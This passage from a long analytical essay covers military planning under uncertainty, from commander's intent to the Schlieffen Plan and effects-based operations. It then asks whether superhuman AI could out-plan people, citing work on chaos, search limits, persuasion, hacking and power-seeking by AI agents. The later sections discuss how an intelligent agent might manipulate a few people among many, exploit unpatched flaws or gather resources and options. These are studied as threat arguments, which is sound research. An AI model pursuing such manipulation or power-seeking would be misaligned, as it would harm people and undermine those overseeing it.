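Modern armed forces have turned this advice into a set of devices. In the United States, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Planning* covers operations by several services together, and the Army and Marine Corps have planning manuals that use much the same terms. (A December 2020 edition of the joint manual replaced that of 2017, according to The Lightning Press' *Joint Operation Planning*.)

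An *assumption* is something planners treat as true without proof because they can't go on planning otherwise. For example, an air force may assume that a neighbouring country will let its aircraft fly over. Planners are supposed to write down each assumption and then find out whether it holds. According to NDU Press (2017), a command's continuing campaign, meaning its everyday operations, should address the assumptions in its contingency plans to reduce uncertainty. The air force might negotiate for overflight permission years before anyone needs it.

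*Commander's intent* is a short statement of an operation's purpose and the situation that should exist at the end. Suppose a company is ordered to seize a bridge and finds it already destroyed. The order alone leaves the captain with nothing to do, but a captain who also knows that the purpose was to stop tanks crossing the river will look for the nearest ford.

Intent makes it safer to delegate decisions, but subordinates also need time to make them. The US Army's rule of thumb is that a headquarters should use at most a third of the available time for its own planning. With 72 hours before an attack, a corps may use 24 hours, its divisions 16, their brigades about 11 and their battalions about 7, which leaves each company 14 hours. If the corps used 48 hours to write a better plan and everyone below it kept to the rule, the companies would have only 7.

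A *reserve* is a force that the commander keeps out of the fight at first. Suppose a general has twelve battalions to defend four river crossings, and the enemy will attack one crossing with a force that takes six battalions to stop. If the general puts three battalions at each crossing, the defence fails wherever the attack comes. If the general instead puts one at each crossing and keeps eight in reserve, nine can defend the crossing under attack, as long as the reserve arrives before the battalion there gives way. But every crossing is weaker at the start, and a feint may draw the reserve to the wrong one.

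A *branch* is an alternative prepared for an event that might force a change of course, such as the loss of a port. A *sequel* is the next operation, chosen according to whether the current one ends in success, stalemate or defeat. Since 2017, US planners have treated contingency plans as branches and sequels of the campaigns that commands conduct continuously. According to NDU Press, such plans should have several options, so that leaders can escalate, or de-escalate and return to the campaign.

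Branches and sequels turn a plan into part of a policy, and as with any policy, the number to prepare multiplies with each stage. If each operation could end in three ways, a staff that prepared a sequel for every result through four successive operations would have to plan 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 operations, of which the army would carry out four. Adding one branch to each operation would double the number of choices at every stage. Staffs therefore prepare only the few branches that seem most likely or most dangerous, and leave the distant ones as outlines.

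| Device | Kind of surprise it helps with | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stated assumptions | Something that planners took for granted is false | Time spent checking, and no help with assumptions that nobody noticed |
| Commander's intent | The task no longer serves its purpose | The commander gives up control over the method |
| Delegated decisions | Events move too fast for a distant headquarters | Units may get in each other's way |
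| Reserve | Trouble or opportunity at an unknown place or time | Fewer troops in the first fight |
| Branches | An event that someone foresaw as possible | Planning time, most of it for events that never happen |
| Sequels | An operation that ends better or worse than expected | The same |

Unlike a branch, which is useful only for an event that somebody foresaw, a reserve can help against an event that nobody imagined. Clausewitz favoured reserves within a battle, but thought it absurd to hold troops back from the battle that would decide the war, because by the time they could act, the war would already be decided.

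The 2017 changes to *Joint Planning* also dropped the separate names for planning in advance and planning in a crisis, because both use the same process. That fits Eisenhower's advice, since a staff that plans in peacetime is practising the process it would use in an emergency, even if it later discards the plan.

### Assumption-based planning

James Dewar and colleagues at RAND turned the advice about assumptions into a procedure for the US Army, published in 1993 as *Assumption-Based Planning*. Planners start with an existing plan and look for ways it could fail.

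Suppose the relief agency plans to supply the far towns next winter over a new bridge on the valley road, and builders should finish the bridge by 1 November. The agency first lists what has to be true for the plan to work. The bridge must be ready, drivers must be available and fuel must stay affordable. The militia that controls the valley must also let the lorries through, but nobody had written this down because the militia has always done so. Dewar was especially concerned with unwritten assumptions like this one.

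For each assumption, the agency asks whether it would have to change the plan much if the assumption were false. If the price of fuel doubled, the agency would pay more and carry on, so it can drop its assumption about fuel prices from the list. The remaining assumptions are "load-bearing", because the plan depends on them.

Next the agency looks for plausible events that could make an assumption fail before winter ends. Many people in the valley are out of work, so drivers will be easy to find. But floods delayed the builders last year, and the militia may split after an election in December. At this point the agency only needs to agree that these events could happen, not estimate how likely they are.

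The agency then chooses *signposts*, observable signs that an assumption is becoming less likely to hold. An unfinished bridge on 1 November would be a clear sign but would come too late. Moving the winter stock over the pass takes five weeks, and snow usually closes the pass in mid-November, so the agency has to know by about 10 October. A better signpost is whether the builders have laid the bridge deck by 15 September. An earlier signpost leaves more time to act but gives more false alarms.

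The last two steps are *shaping actions*, which make an assumption more likely to hold, and *hedging actions*, which prepare for its failure. Paying the builders for a night shift and reaching an agreement with both wings of the militia are shaping actions. Sending some medicine over the pass in September is a hedging action. An agency that can afford both the night shift and the early delivery may want both, because the night shift does nothing for the towns if the bridge is late anyway, and the early delivery is wasted effort if the bridge is finished on time.

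The method needs neither probabilities nor a computer model, so it is easier to use than the formal decision rules, but it relies on people to notice what they are taking for granted. In his later book on the method (2002), Dewar promises only to reduce "avoidable surprises". The method also tends to protect the existing plan. An agency that spends all its effort on saving the bridge plan may never ask whether the haulier's plan depends on fewer assumptions.

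### Germany in 1914

Germany's 1914 campaign against France is a hard test of this advice, because the elder Moltke had once led the army that fought it. Germany expected to fight France and Russia at once. Alfred von Schlieffen, chief of the General Staff until the end of 1905, proposed sending most of the army through Belgium to defeat France quickly while a small force held off the Russians, who would be slow to mobilise. His successor, the elder Moltke's nephew, also called Helmuth von Moltke, led the army in 1914.

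According to GHDI, an online collection of German historical documents, the Germans did not anticipate strong Belgian resistance, the arrival of a British force or the sudden Russian advance into East Prussia. They also needed the French to react slowly.

| What the plan depended on | What happened | What Germany had ready |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium would cause little delay | The last forts at Liège held out until 16 August | Very heavy siege guns |
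| Russia would attack late | Russian troops invaded East Prussia in mid-August | One army, which destroyed a Russian army at Tannenberg |
| British troops would hardly matter | They fought at Mons on 23 August and on the Marne in September | Nothing specific |
| France could not regroup in time | French trains carried troops from the eastern frontier to the Paris area | Nothing comparable, as the German right wing was advancing on foot |

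Germany dealt with the failures it had hedged against, and kept East Prussia despite the Russian attack. But it had no hedge against France still fighting after six weeks. In early September the German First Army passed east of Paris, and a new French army attacked its flank. The First Army turned to meet the attack, which opened a gap between it and the Second Army, and British and French troops advanced into the gap. The Germans began to retreat on 9 September, and the war in the west then settled into trenches.

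Historians disagree about why the Schlieffen Plan failed. After the war, former staff officers such as Wilhelm Groener argued that it would have worked if the younger Moltke had not weakened the right wing. According to GHDI, he did weaken it, to send more troops east, and Germany never carried out the original version in full. But most of the troops he moved when revising the plan went to the left wing, in Alsace and Lorraine. He did send two corps to East Prussia in late August 1914, but they arrived too late for the Battle of Tannenberg.

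Gerhard Ritter, who published Schlieffen's memorandum in 1956, thought the plan had been a reckless gamble from the start. Martin van Creveld argued in *Supplying War* (1977) that the army had already advanced beyond the reach of its railways, so a stronger right wing would have been even harder to feed. In 1999 Terence Zuber claimed that there had never been a Schlieffen plan. He thought that the memorandum, which used divisions that did not exist, was an argument for a larger army, and that officers excused their defeat by presenting it as a winning plan that had not been followed. Terence Holmes, Annika Mombauer and others have rejected Zuber's claim.

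The campaign therefore can't show whether Schlieffen's own scheme, with its stronger right wing, would have worked. Ritter's and van Creveld's objections still seem stronger than Groener's defence, because Groener had reputations to protect and more troops would not have repaired railways or slowed French trains.

The German General Staff maintained an alternative plan for deploying against Russia until 1913, when the younger Moltke let it lapse. On 1 August 1914 a mistaken report suggested that Britain would keep France out of the war, and the Kaiser asked for the army to go east instead. Moltke answered that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men. His head of railways, Hermann von Staabs, later claimed that it would have been possible. Whoever was right, an up-to-date eastern plan would have settled the question, and maintaining one would have taken a few staff officers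 some time each year. The elder Moltke had kept several such plans. In his last years in office he also doubted that Germany could completely defeat either France or Russia in a two-front war, and he planned for limited offensives and a negotiated peace.

Delegation also worked less well than in 1870. The commanders of the First and Second Armies each made decisions that seemed sensible given their own situation, but nobody with authority over both was near enough to keep them together. Moltke was in Luxembourg with poor communications, and on 8 September he sent a lieutenant colonel, Richard Hentsch, round the armies by car to find out what was happening. It isn't clear that tighter control would have helped, since headquarters knew less than the armies did.

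### Prediction and effects-based operations

In a 1992 article in *International Security*, the historian Alan Beyerchen used the science of nonlinear systems to explain Clausewitz's pessimism about prediction. In a linear system, effects are proportional to their causes and the effects of separate causes add up, but neither is true of war. A tank that runs out of fuel one kilometre short of a bridge doesn't achieve 95% of its mission, and two attacks at once may succeed where each alone would fail. Beyerchen found three sources of unpredictability in *On War*: interaction with an enemy who reacts, friction and chance. He noted that Clausewitz compared war to an object suspended between three magnets, representing passion, chance and political purpose. A real pendulum above three magnets follows a path that is almost impossible to repeat.

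The comparison is illuminating, but nobody has measured how fast a small error grows in a war. A nonlinear system need not be chaotic, and a pendulum that loses energy soon comes to rest near one of the magnets, so much of its future is predictable. Some military results, such as the defeat of a small army by one ten times its size in open country, are also easy enough to forecast. Beyerchen's argument is a good reason to distrust long chains of military cause and effect, but it doesn't prove that every plan fails.

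American officers developed an approach called *effects-based operations*, which depends on predicting chains of cause and effect. Planners start from the result they want and work back to actions that should produce it. Air planners used the idea in the Gulf War of 1991. A few bombs could be enough to stop an Iraqi air-defence centre from working, so they didn't try to flatten every one. US Joint Forces Command, which developed ideas for all the services, extended the approach to whole societies. Its analysts tried to map an adversary's political, military, economic and social systems as a network, and to predict how damage to one part would affect the rest.

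The command tested these ideas in 2002 in a large war game, Millennium Challenge. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general who played the enemy, avoided radio by sending orders with motorcycle couriers, then struck first with missiles and small boats and sank much of the simulated American fleet. The organisers restored the ships and continued under tighter rules. A single game proves little about real ships, but this one showed how an opponent can avoid behaving as planners predict from their network.

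In August 2008 General James Mattis, who then led Joint Forces Command, told the command to stop using the concept of effects-based operations. He wrote that it assumed unachievable predictability and called for unattainable knowledge of the enemy. He also thought it led to micromanagement, because a staff that believes it can calculate effects wants to control every action. But he made an exception for "closed systems", such as power grids and railways, where planners can measure the effect of an attack.

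Defenders of effects-based operations replied that Mattis had blamed a sound idea for the faults of a bad version. Paul Carpenter and William Andrews, two Air Force colonels, pointed to its record in air campaigns and argued that Joint Forces Command had overcomplicated it with elaborate databases. Tomislav Ruby argued that commanders who ignore the effects they want will just count the targets they have destroyed. Van Riper answered that the useful part, linking actions to aims, was much older than the new terms.

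Mattis and the defenders of effects-based planning disagree less than their language suggests. Suppose planners hope that bombing power stations will stop factories, that the lost production will cause shortages, and that the shortages will make a government negotiate. If each link has a 70% chance of holding, the whole chain has a 34% chance. Aerial photographs can show within a day whether the lights have gone out, so planners can correct the first link. They may wait months to learn whether the government is weakening, and even then they won't know why. Both sides accept effects-based planning for the first link. Mattis has the better case on the last one, because the defenders cited successes against equipment and buildings but no record of correct forecasts about governments.

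### Betts on whether strategy is an illusion

If results so rarely follow plans, strategy may be a story people tell afterwards. The political scientist Richard Betts takes this possibility seriously in "Is Strategy an Illusion?" (2000), where he examines ten objections to the idea that leaders can use force in a calculated way to reach political goals. Some objections concern prediction and friction, while others concern leaders who misunderstand their own motives, cultures that interpret the same threat differently, military organisations that follow their own routines, and democracies that compromise until the plan no longer makes sense.

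Betts admits that it is hard to tell good strategy from luck. When Winston Churchill decided in 1940 that Britain would fight on, he could not convincingly explain how it could win. The decision looks brilliant now because Germany attacked the Soviet Union and the United States entered the war, neither of which Churchill controlled. A plan that failed may likewise have been a reasonable bet.

He doesn't accept that war is therefore random. If it were, there would be no reason to prefer one general or plan over another. He concludes that strategy is difficult and often fails but is sometimes possible. He says leaders can't do without it, because killing people without some idea of how that will serve a purpose is indefensible.

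Betts recommends simpler strategies, with fewer steps that depend on one another, and more reluctance to go to war for small stakes. If each uncertain step has the 70% chance of success used above, a strategy with one such step is about twice as likely to succeed as a strategy with three. But a simple strategy is often easier for the enemy to guess, and one that relies on overwhelming strength is available only to the stronger side. A weaker army may have to choose a complicated plan with a poor chance of success because every simple plan it has would certainly fail.

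## Whether greater intelligence overcomes the limits

A more intelligent military staff might find a simple plan for its weak army that everyone else had missed, but only if such a plan exists. People disagree about how many better plans remain for an agent far more intelligent than any general to find. Sceptics think it would soon run out, while their critics think people have found only a small share of the good plans so far.

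### The sceptical argument

Different writers have defended different parts of the sceptical argument. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. An agent succeeds by predicting what its actions will do and searching for the best ones.
2. Prediction and search improve only with the logarithm of the resources that go into them.
3. People, with the tools they have, are already close to the best that any agent could do.
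4. A far more intelligent agent would therefore plan only slightly better than people do.

In exhaustive search and in forecasts of chaotic systems, how far ahead one can look grows only with the logarithm of the resources used, and this follows from arithmetic. Heninger and Johnson suspect that something similar explains why the accuracy of weather forecasts has risen roughly linearly while computing power has grown exponentially.

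Even if planning improves slowly with intelligence, people might still be far below what is possible. The argument that greater intelligence would improve planning only slightly therefore also depends on people being near the ceiling. Even then, a slightly better planner can win nearly every time in contests where the better plan wins everything. To show that greater intelligence would change little, one must also show that small advantages in planning have small effects.

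### An equation and a chess engine

The computer scientist Curry Guinn tested the claim about logarithms in *Limits of the Technological Singularity*. The "singularity" is the idea that machines able to design better machines would set off runaway growth in intelligence. Guinn considers one agent more intelligent than another if it is better at predicting the future and choosing actions that serve its goals.

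Guinn's first example is a number that starts at 0.5. At each step, a computer squares the number and subtracts 1.9, which gives −1.65, then 0.82, then −1.22, without ever repeating. If the number is an object's position in metres, an error of 10^-10 metres at the start ruins the forecast after 49 steps. A measurement a million times more precise extends the forecast to 74 steps, so the error must grow by a factor of about 1.74 at each step. An initial error of the Planck length, about 10^-35 metres, which he takes as the smallest distance anyone could measure, gives about 154 steps. In a second example, three bodies moving under each other's gravity, the same millionfold improvement extends the forecast from 1,865 seconds to 10,394.

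The arithmetic is right, but both forecasters know the equation exactly. Someone who had only a list of past positions could predict very little until they discovered the rule, and could then predict 49 steps ahead. Discovering rules is a large part of what intelligence does, and nothing in the example suggests that the returns to discovering them are logarithmic. The forecasters also can't influence the object. By the data-rate theorem, an agent that could nudge it after each step would need less than one bit of information per step to keep the error bounded.

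For his second test, Guinn had the chess engine Stockfish play itself 100 times and stopped each game after 20 moves. He then had the engine choose the next move after examining a limited number of positions, and doubled the limit from one trial to the next. He checked whether each choice was among the three best moves the engine found after examining about 17 billion positions, a search that took about four hours. Agreement rose steeply at first and then levelled off. The engine was as likely to pick one of those three moves after 8 million positions as after a billion. Beyond about half a million positions, each doubling changed the chosen move in only about 5% of cases.

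Guinn measured agreement because he distrusts Elo ratings, the usual measure of chess strength, which are calculated from game results. If one player always beats another, he points out, the results can't show whether it is twice as good or a million times as good. But agreement has worse faults as a measure of strength. It penalizes choosing a different but equally good move as much as a blunder that loses the game. It also treats the engine's deep search as correct, so it misses any mistake the engine makes at every depth. Guinn himself mentions that AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, decisively beat Stockfish in a 1,000-game match, so Stockfish's preferred moves were not always the best ones. With only 100 positions, the test could also easily miss a difference of a few percentage points.

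Small differences in moves also add up over a game. If more search changes 5% of moves, it changes at least one move in 87% of games that last 40 moves. Guinn accepts that a player who finds a better move 5% of the time, and never a worse one, would win 60–70% of games. That is an advantage of about 70 to 150 Elo points. If each doubling of search gave even the smaller advantage, ten doublings would give 700 points, enough to score 98%. This estimate overstates the real gain, because some of the changed moves are no better and strong players draw more often. Even so, a planner can get only logarithmic returns from search and still win nearly every game.

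### Human leaders with AI advisers

In response to such advantages, Guinn argues that people could use equally powerful machines as tools. Two other computer scientists, Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, built a fuller argument on this idea in 2022. They compared two companies, one led by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers and the other run entirely by AI.

Barak and Edelman call a goal short-term if others can judge the result on its merits, as they can with a bridge design, a computer program or a game of chess. A long-term goal, such as raising a company's value over ten years, needs a strategy that nobody can judge with confidence until it has been carried out. As the planning horizon lengthens, good forecasts at first take more skill. Past the forecast horizon, a simple baseline that takes little skill to use does as well as anything. They conclude that returns to intelligence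 shrink at long horizons, so that AI engineers would be far better than human ones, but an AI chief executive would have little advantage over a person with AI advisers.

Barak and Edelman argue that processing information quickly is not the key to leading a company or country. They cite data that Dal Bó and colleagues took from the Swedish army's entrance tests. Men who became doctors, lawyers or engineers tended to have higher cognitive scores than men who became politicians or chief executives, although the leaders were paid more. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing speed were the key, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scores, and they don't.

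Critics objected that this confuses the value of intelligence with the way leaders are selected. Suppose success as a leader depends equally on four unrelated qualities, such as intelligence, charm, stamina and good contacts, and that the one person in a thousand with the highest total becomes a leader. These leaders would average about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean in intelligence, even though every extra point of intelligence helps. If intelligence were all that mattered, they would average 3.4. Under the original assumptions, an agent that was only average in the other three qualities would match a typical leader if its intelligence were about 6.7 standard deviations above the mean.

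Barak and Edelman partially answer this by arguing that companies pay chief executives so much that they would already have hired cleverer ones if greater intelligence helped. But companies have only been able to hire people. The Swedish scores can't show whether intelligence would keep helping at levels no person has reached, and assuming that it would is as speculative as assuming that it wouldn't.

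Barak and Edelman also argue for human leaders on the grounds that checking an answer is usually easier than finding it. An AI adviser could explain a plan to a chief executive who would never have thought of it. This works well for a bridge or a proof but badly for long-term strategy, which they define as something nobody can assess in advance. A leader who can't check the advice has to trust it or ignore it, and one who always trusts it adds nothing to the decision.

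In the 1990s and 2000s, a person working with a chess engine could beat the engine alone. *Complexity no Bar to AI* reports that by 2018 the human partner no longer added anything. Chess is a short-term task by Barak and Edelman's definition, so this doesn't refute their argument, but it does show that people working with AI can keep up only while they contribute something the AI lacks.

### How close people are to the ceiling

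Chaos limits performance on some tasks to a low level that even unlimited intelligence couldn't exceed, but Heninger and Johnson accept that many other tasks leave plenty of room to outperform people. Their argument therefore establishes that limits exist, but how far people fall short of them still has to be shown for each task.

In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they expect AI to far outperform people in relatively few real tasks, such as chess, where people are too slow. They think people are already near the limit in political forecasting and in persuading others to act against their own interests. Forecasting results so far fit this view, since AI systems have matched the best human forecasters on short questions but not clearly surpassed them. But Narayanan and Kapoor don't settle how much to allow for people's poor calibration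 and limited patience, which matters because the ability to work on a problem for longer could itself give a machine a large advantage.

Persuasion is harder to test. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that experiments usually ask people to change an opinion or give up a small sum, which reveals little about whether an AI could talk them into something dangerous. Barak and Edelman are also sceptical, remarking that superior intelligence hardly helps a person talk a dog out of a bone. A critic replied that a person is still much better at this than another dog, because a person can offer the dog something it wants more. Heninger and Johnson suggest that chaos in the brain may make some human behaviour unpredictable, and precise, long-term control of a person therefore difficult. That seems right for one chosen person, but a manipulator who needs only a few people out of many has an easier task.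 If a message works on 1% of readers, sending it to 10,000 people wins over about 100, and the sender doesn't have to predict which ones.

People may plan well below the limit in some fields. Sotala cites the psychologist Gary Klein's finding that people's mental simulations usually involve about three causes and six steps, while computer models can track thousands of variables. In one of Klein's cases, a professor predicted fairly accurately how Poland's economy would change as it left socialism, using only inflation, unemployment and the exchange rate. Less skilled experts considered two of these factors and didn't simulate anything. Sotala takes this as a sign that a slightly larger model can produce much better predictions. A sceptic could instead conclude that the three variables captured most of what anyone could have predicted.

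Feedback may partly explain why experts perform better in some fields than in others. Sotala reproduces a 1992 list by James Shanteau, in which weather forecasters, chess masters and accountants perform well, and stockbrokers, parole officers and intelligence analysts perform badly. The first group repeatedly face similar tasks and soon learn whether they were right. Poor human performance in politics or strategy may therefore reflect a lack of practice rather than a limit on what is possible. But a machine would need feedback too. Narayanan and Kapoor note that AlphaZero taught itself to play board games in hours, while self-driving cars took over two decades because developers had to make each version safe before they could collect more data on real roads. Experiments on economies and organisations would take even longer.

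The broadest objection to the chaos argument is that it applies to people as well as machines. Its premises are that chaotic systems are common, that planning requires prediction, and that nobody can predict chaotic systems for long. If these premises showed that a very intelligent machine couldn't achieve much, they would also show that people couldn't, but people have eradicated smallpox and landed on the Moon.

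One sceptical answer is that people have already discovered most of the world's useful regularities, and that what remains is mostly noise. Nobody has shown this, and it is hard to reconcile with the further progress most people expect from science. The other answer, from Barak and Edelman, is that human achievements came from accumulated knowledge rather than individual intelligence. Newton went further than Archimedes because he lived later and had more to build on. This explains the past well, but it doesn't imply a limit for a machine that could learn everything people have written and add to it faster than they do.

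### Hard problems and small advantages

*Complexity no Bar to AI*, by the writer Gwern Branwen, answers a version of the sceptical argument based on complexity theory. According to this version, most important problems belong to hard classes such as NP, so the best agent can solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals and gains only a slight advantage over them by doing so.

Besides distinguishing worst cases from ordinary ones, Gwern points out that complexity classes ignore how fast a particular agent works. One agent may be a million times faster than another even though difficulty grows at the same rate for both. The sceptics are right that this speed hardly helps in solving exponentially hard problems exactly, but an agent competing with people doesn't need exact answers. Gwern quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who says that robots would only need imperfect shortcuts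 better than the ones evolution gave us.

Diminishing returns can also go together with very large effects. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, 113 times as many as a cat's, and Gwern thinks that each additional neuron probably added less than the one before. The result was still a species that controls the fate of most others. (Barak and Edelman would give much of the credit to language and culture.)

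A small advantage matters more when an agent can use it many times. Gwern estimates from ratings that the 2016 chess engine Komodo would score about 94% against Magnus Carlsen at his peak, and would therefore win about 99.8% of best-of-five matches. Much smaller advantages also grow with repetition, as long as the exchanges are independent.

| Chance of winning each exchange | Best of 11 | Best of 101 | Best of 1,001 |
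|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 53% | 58% | 74% |
| 55% | 63% | 84% | 99.9% |
| 60% | 75% | 98% | Over 99.9% |

Exchanges in real conflicts are often not independent. An agent may not know in advance whether its methods suit a particular opponent. If its chance of winning each exchange is 45% against half of its opponents and 65% against the rest, the average is still 55%, but it wins only 58% of best-of-101 contests. Early exchanges may also decide later ones, as when the winner of the first battles captures the loser's supplies. If the first 11 exchanges decide the contest, an agent with a 55% chance in each wins 63% of the time. An opponent who learns will reduce the agent's advantage as the contest goes on. A single loss may also be fatal, in which case the agent must win every exchange.

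Small advantages are more reliable in repeated, separate contests with limited losses, such as trading shares or bidding for contracts, than in a single war, where many engagements depend on the same few assumptions.

### Growth and plans that avoid the unpredictable

The AI safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy replied to Barak and Edelman that they had misapplied chaos theory. In a chaotic system that stays within fixed bounds, the effects of the starting state eventually fade, and only the long-run average can be forecast. Resources and technology have no such bounds on any scale that matters to planners. Economies have kept growing for centuries without settling to an average, so the effects of an early advantage need not fade.

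Suppose one country's economy grows by 2% a year and another's by 3%, and random shocks move each one up or down by about 5% a year. The faster-growing country has a 67% chance of being ahead after ten years, 84% after 50 and 92% after 100. Nobody can predict the shocks, but the effect of faster growth becomes clearer with time because it adds up faster than the shocks do.

Barak and Edelman answered that such a system has a predictable part, which a simple rule describes well, and a chaotic part, which is only noise in the long run. More complicated rules tend to be more sensitive to noise, so the simple rule predicts better. This is a reasonable answer about forecasting growth, but an agent that can raise its own growth rate gains from doing so even if its forecasts are no better than anyone else's. The example simply assumes that intelligence adds a percentage point to that rate, and the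 actual effect remains an open question.

A capable agent can also choose plans that avoid unpredictable steps. A double pendulum is a standard example of a chaotic system, but an engineer can keep one balanced upside down by vibrating its support fast enough, without having to predict how it would fall.

Searching more plans makes it easier to find one whose steps all have predictable results. Suppose a plan needs five steps and only a fifth of the available steps have predictable results. Then one plan in 3,125 is predictable throughout. A planner who considers 100 plans has a 3% chance of finding one, while an agent that examines a million will find about 320. But the agent must also recognise these plans. If it mistakes 10% of unpredictable steps for predictable ones, about 1,700 plans will look predictable throughout, and fewer than one in five of them will be. This is another form of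 the optimizer's curse, so a wider search is useful only to an agent with good judgement.

Computer hacking is the usual example of a short plan with reliable steps. Barak and Edelman reply that finding security flaws is a well-defined, short-term task, so defenders could use AI for it too. Whether this protects them depends on which flaws each side misses. Suppose a system has 1,000 flaws, each side can find 99% of them, and the defenders repair the 990 they find. The attackers have no way in if they miss the same ten flaws as the defenders, but they can exploit all ten if the flaws they miss are different ones.

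For some goals, such as having clear weather on a particular day two months from now, no plan has a predictable outcome. Intelligence helps more when a goal leaves the timing or method open. For example, an agent that can use any clear day can wait for one.

### Resources as a substitute for forecasts

An agent that can't predict which opportunities will arise can still collect things that would be useful in most cases, such as money, information and allies. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with almost any goal would tend to acquire resources and protect themselves. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a version of this claim in 2021. In Markov decision processes with certain symmetries, most possible goals make it best to move towards states that keep more outcomes within reach.

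Suppose one road leads to a single village and another to a junction with roads to three others, and a relief agency will learn which village most needs help only at the end of the road it takes. If all four are equally likely to be the neediest, the road to the junction leads to the right village 75% of the time. If the value of helping each village is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, the single village is worth 50 on average and the best of the three is worth 75. The agency should therefore be willing to give up as much as 25 of that value to keep three options open. The average value of the best option rises to 91 with ten villages in reach and 99 with a hundred, so most of the benefit comes from the first few options.

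The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examined what an agent would rationally choose if its desires were picked at random. He found that it would tend to favour actions that leave less to chance, preserve its desires and give it more choices later. He did not find that it would tend to acquire resources or improve itself, and he concluded that the tendencies he did find give at best weak support for predictions that very intelligent machines would cause a catastrophe.

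Gallow's distinction between options and resources matters for planning because money usually adds options, but collecting it takes time and may alarm rivals who would otherwise have left the agent alone. The theorem of Turner and colleagues also describes agents that already know how their world works and act optimally in it, not agents that can't forecast. Even so, the argument weakens the claim that success requires long forecasts, since an agent can save money and wait for news with only a rough idea of what might be useful. People, companies and states already do this, so a more intelligent agent gains an advantage only if it collects resources faster or uses them better.

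### How the argument fares in different fields

Nothing in these disputes supports a single answer for every kind of planning.

| Field | What limits a planner | Room above the best people |
|---|---|---|
| Chess and Go | Search | Large, and programs already use it |
| Delivery tours | Search | Large above unaided people, very small above people with good software |
| Weather on a given day two months ahead | Chaos | None in detail, perhaps some in probabilities |
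| A coin-tossing opponent in matching pennies | Chance | None |
| Political events a few months ahead | Chance and missing information | Unknown |
| Software and engineering | Search and the time that tests take | Probably large, because tests quickly expose bad designs |
| Running a company or country for decades | Missing information, opponents and slow feedback | Unknown |

The claim that success depends on prediction and search is roughly true everywhere, but many tasks need only short or approximate forecasts. The logarithmic claim holds for exhaustive search and for watching a chaotic system, but fails where an agent can find a new rule, divide a problem into parts or correct its course. The claim that people are near the ceiling is the least generally true of the three. It is plainly false in chess and true in matching pennies, and nobody has good evidence either way for long-term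 strategy.

Several of the sceptics' assumptions about AI are now out of date. In 2020 Guinn wrote that neural networks reach a point where no amount of extra data or computation improves them. By 2022 Barak and Edelman were citing "scaling laws", under which larger networks trained on more data keep improving at a predictable rate. They also wrote that reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, had had very little success outside games and other simple settings, but since 2024 developers have used it to train language models to reason through problems and carry out long tasks.

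Barak and Edelman had a plausible reason to doubt that agents could learn long tasks from rewards. If each step has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, only about one attempt in 170 gets through 100 steps and earns a reward. But developers start with models that have already learned a lot from text. If such a model has only a 0.5% chance of reaching a dead end at each step, it completes about 61% of attempts and earns rewards often enough to learn from them. Language models now write valid plans with hundreds of steps, and METR's task time horizons for the best agents have risen from minutes to at least 16 hours.

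A sixteen-hour task that a program or an expert can grade is still a short-term goal in Barak and Edelman's sense. Their main claim, about strategies that take years, remains untested, and testing it will be slow. If AI-run companies beat companies run by people with AI advisers in 55% of independent contests, detecting the difference reliably would take about 800 contests.
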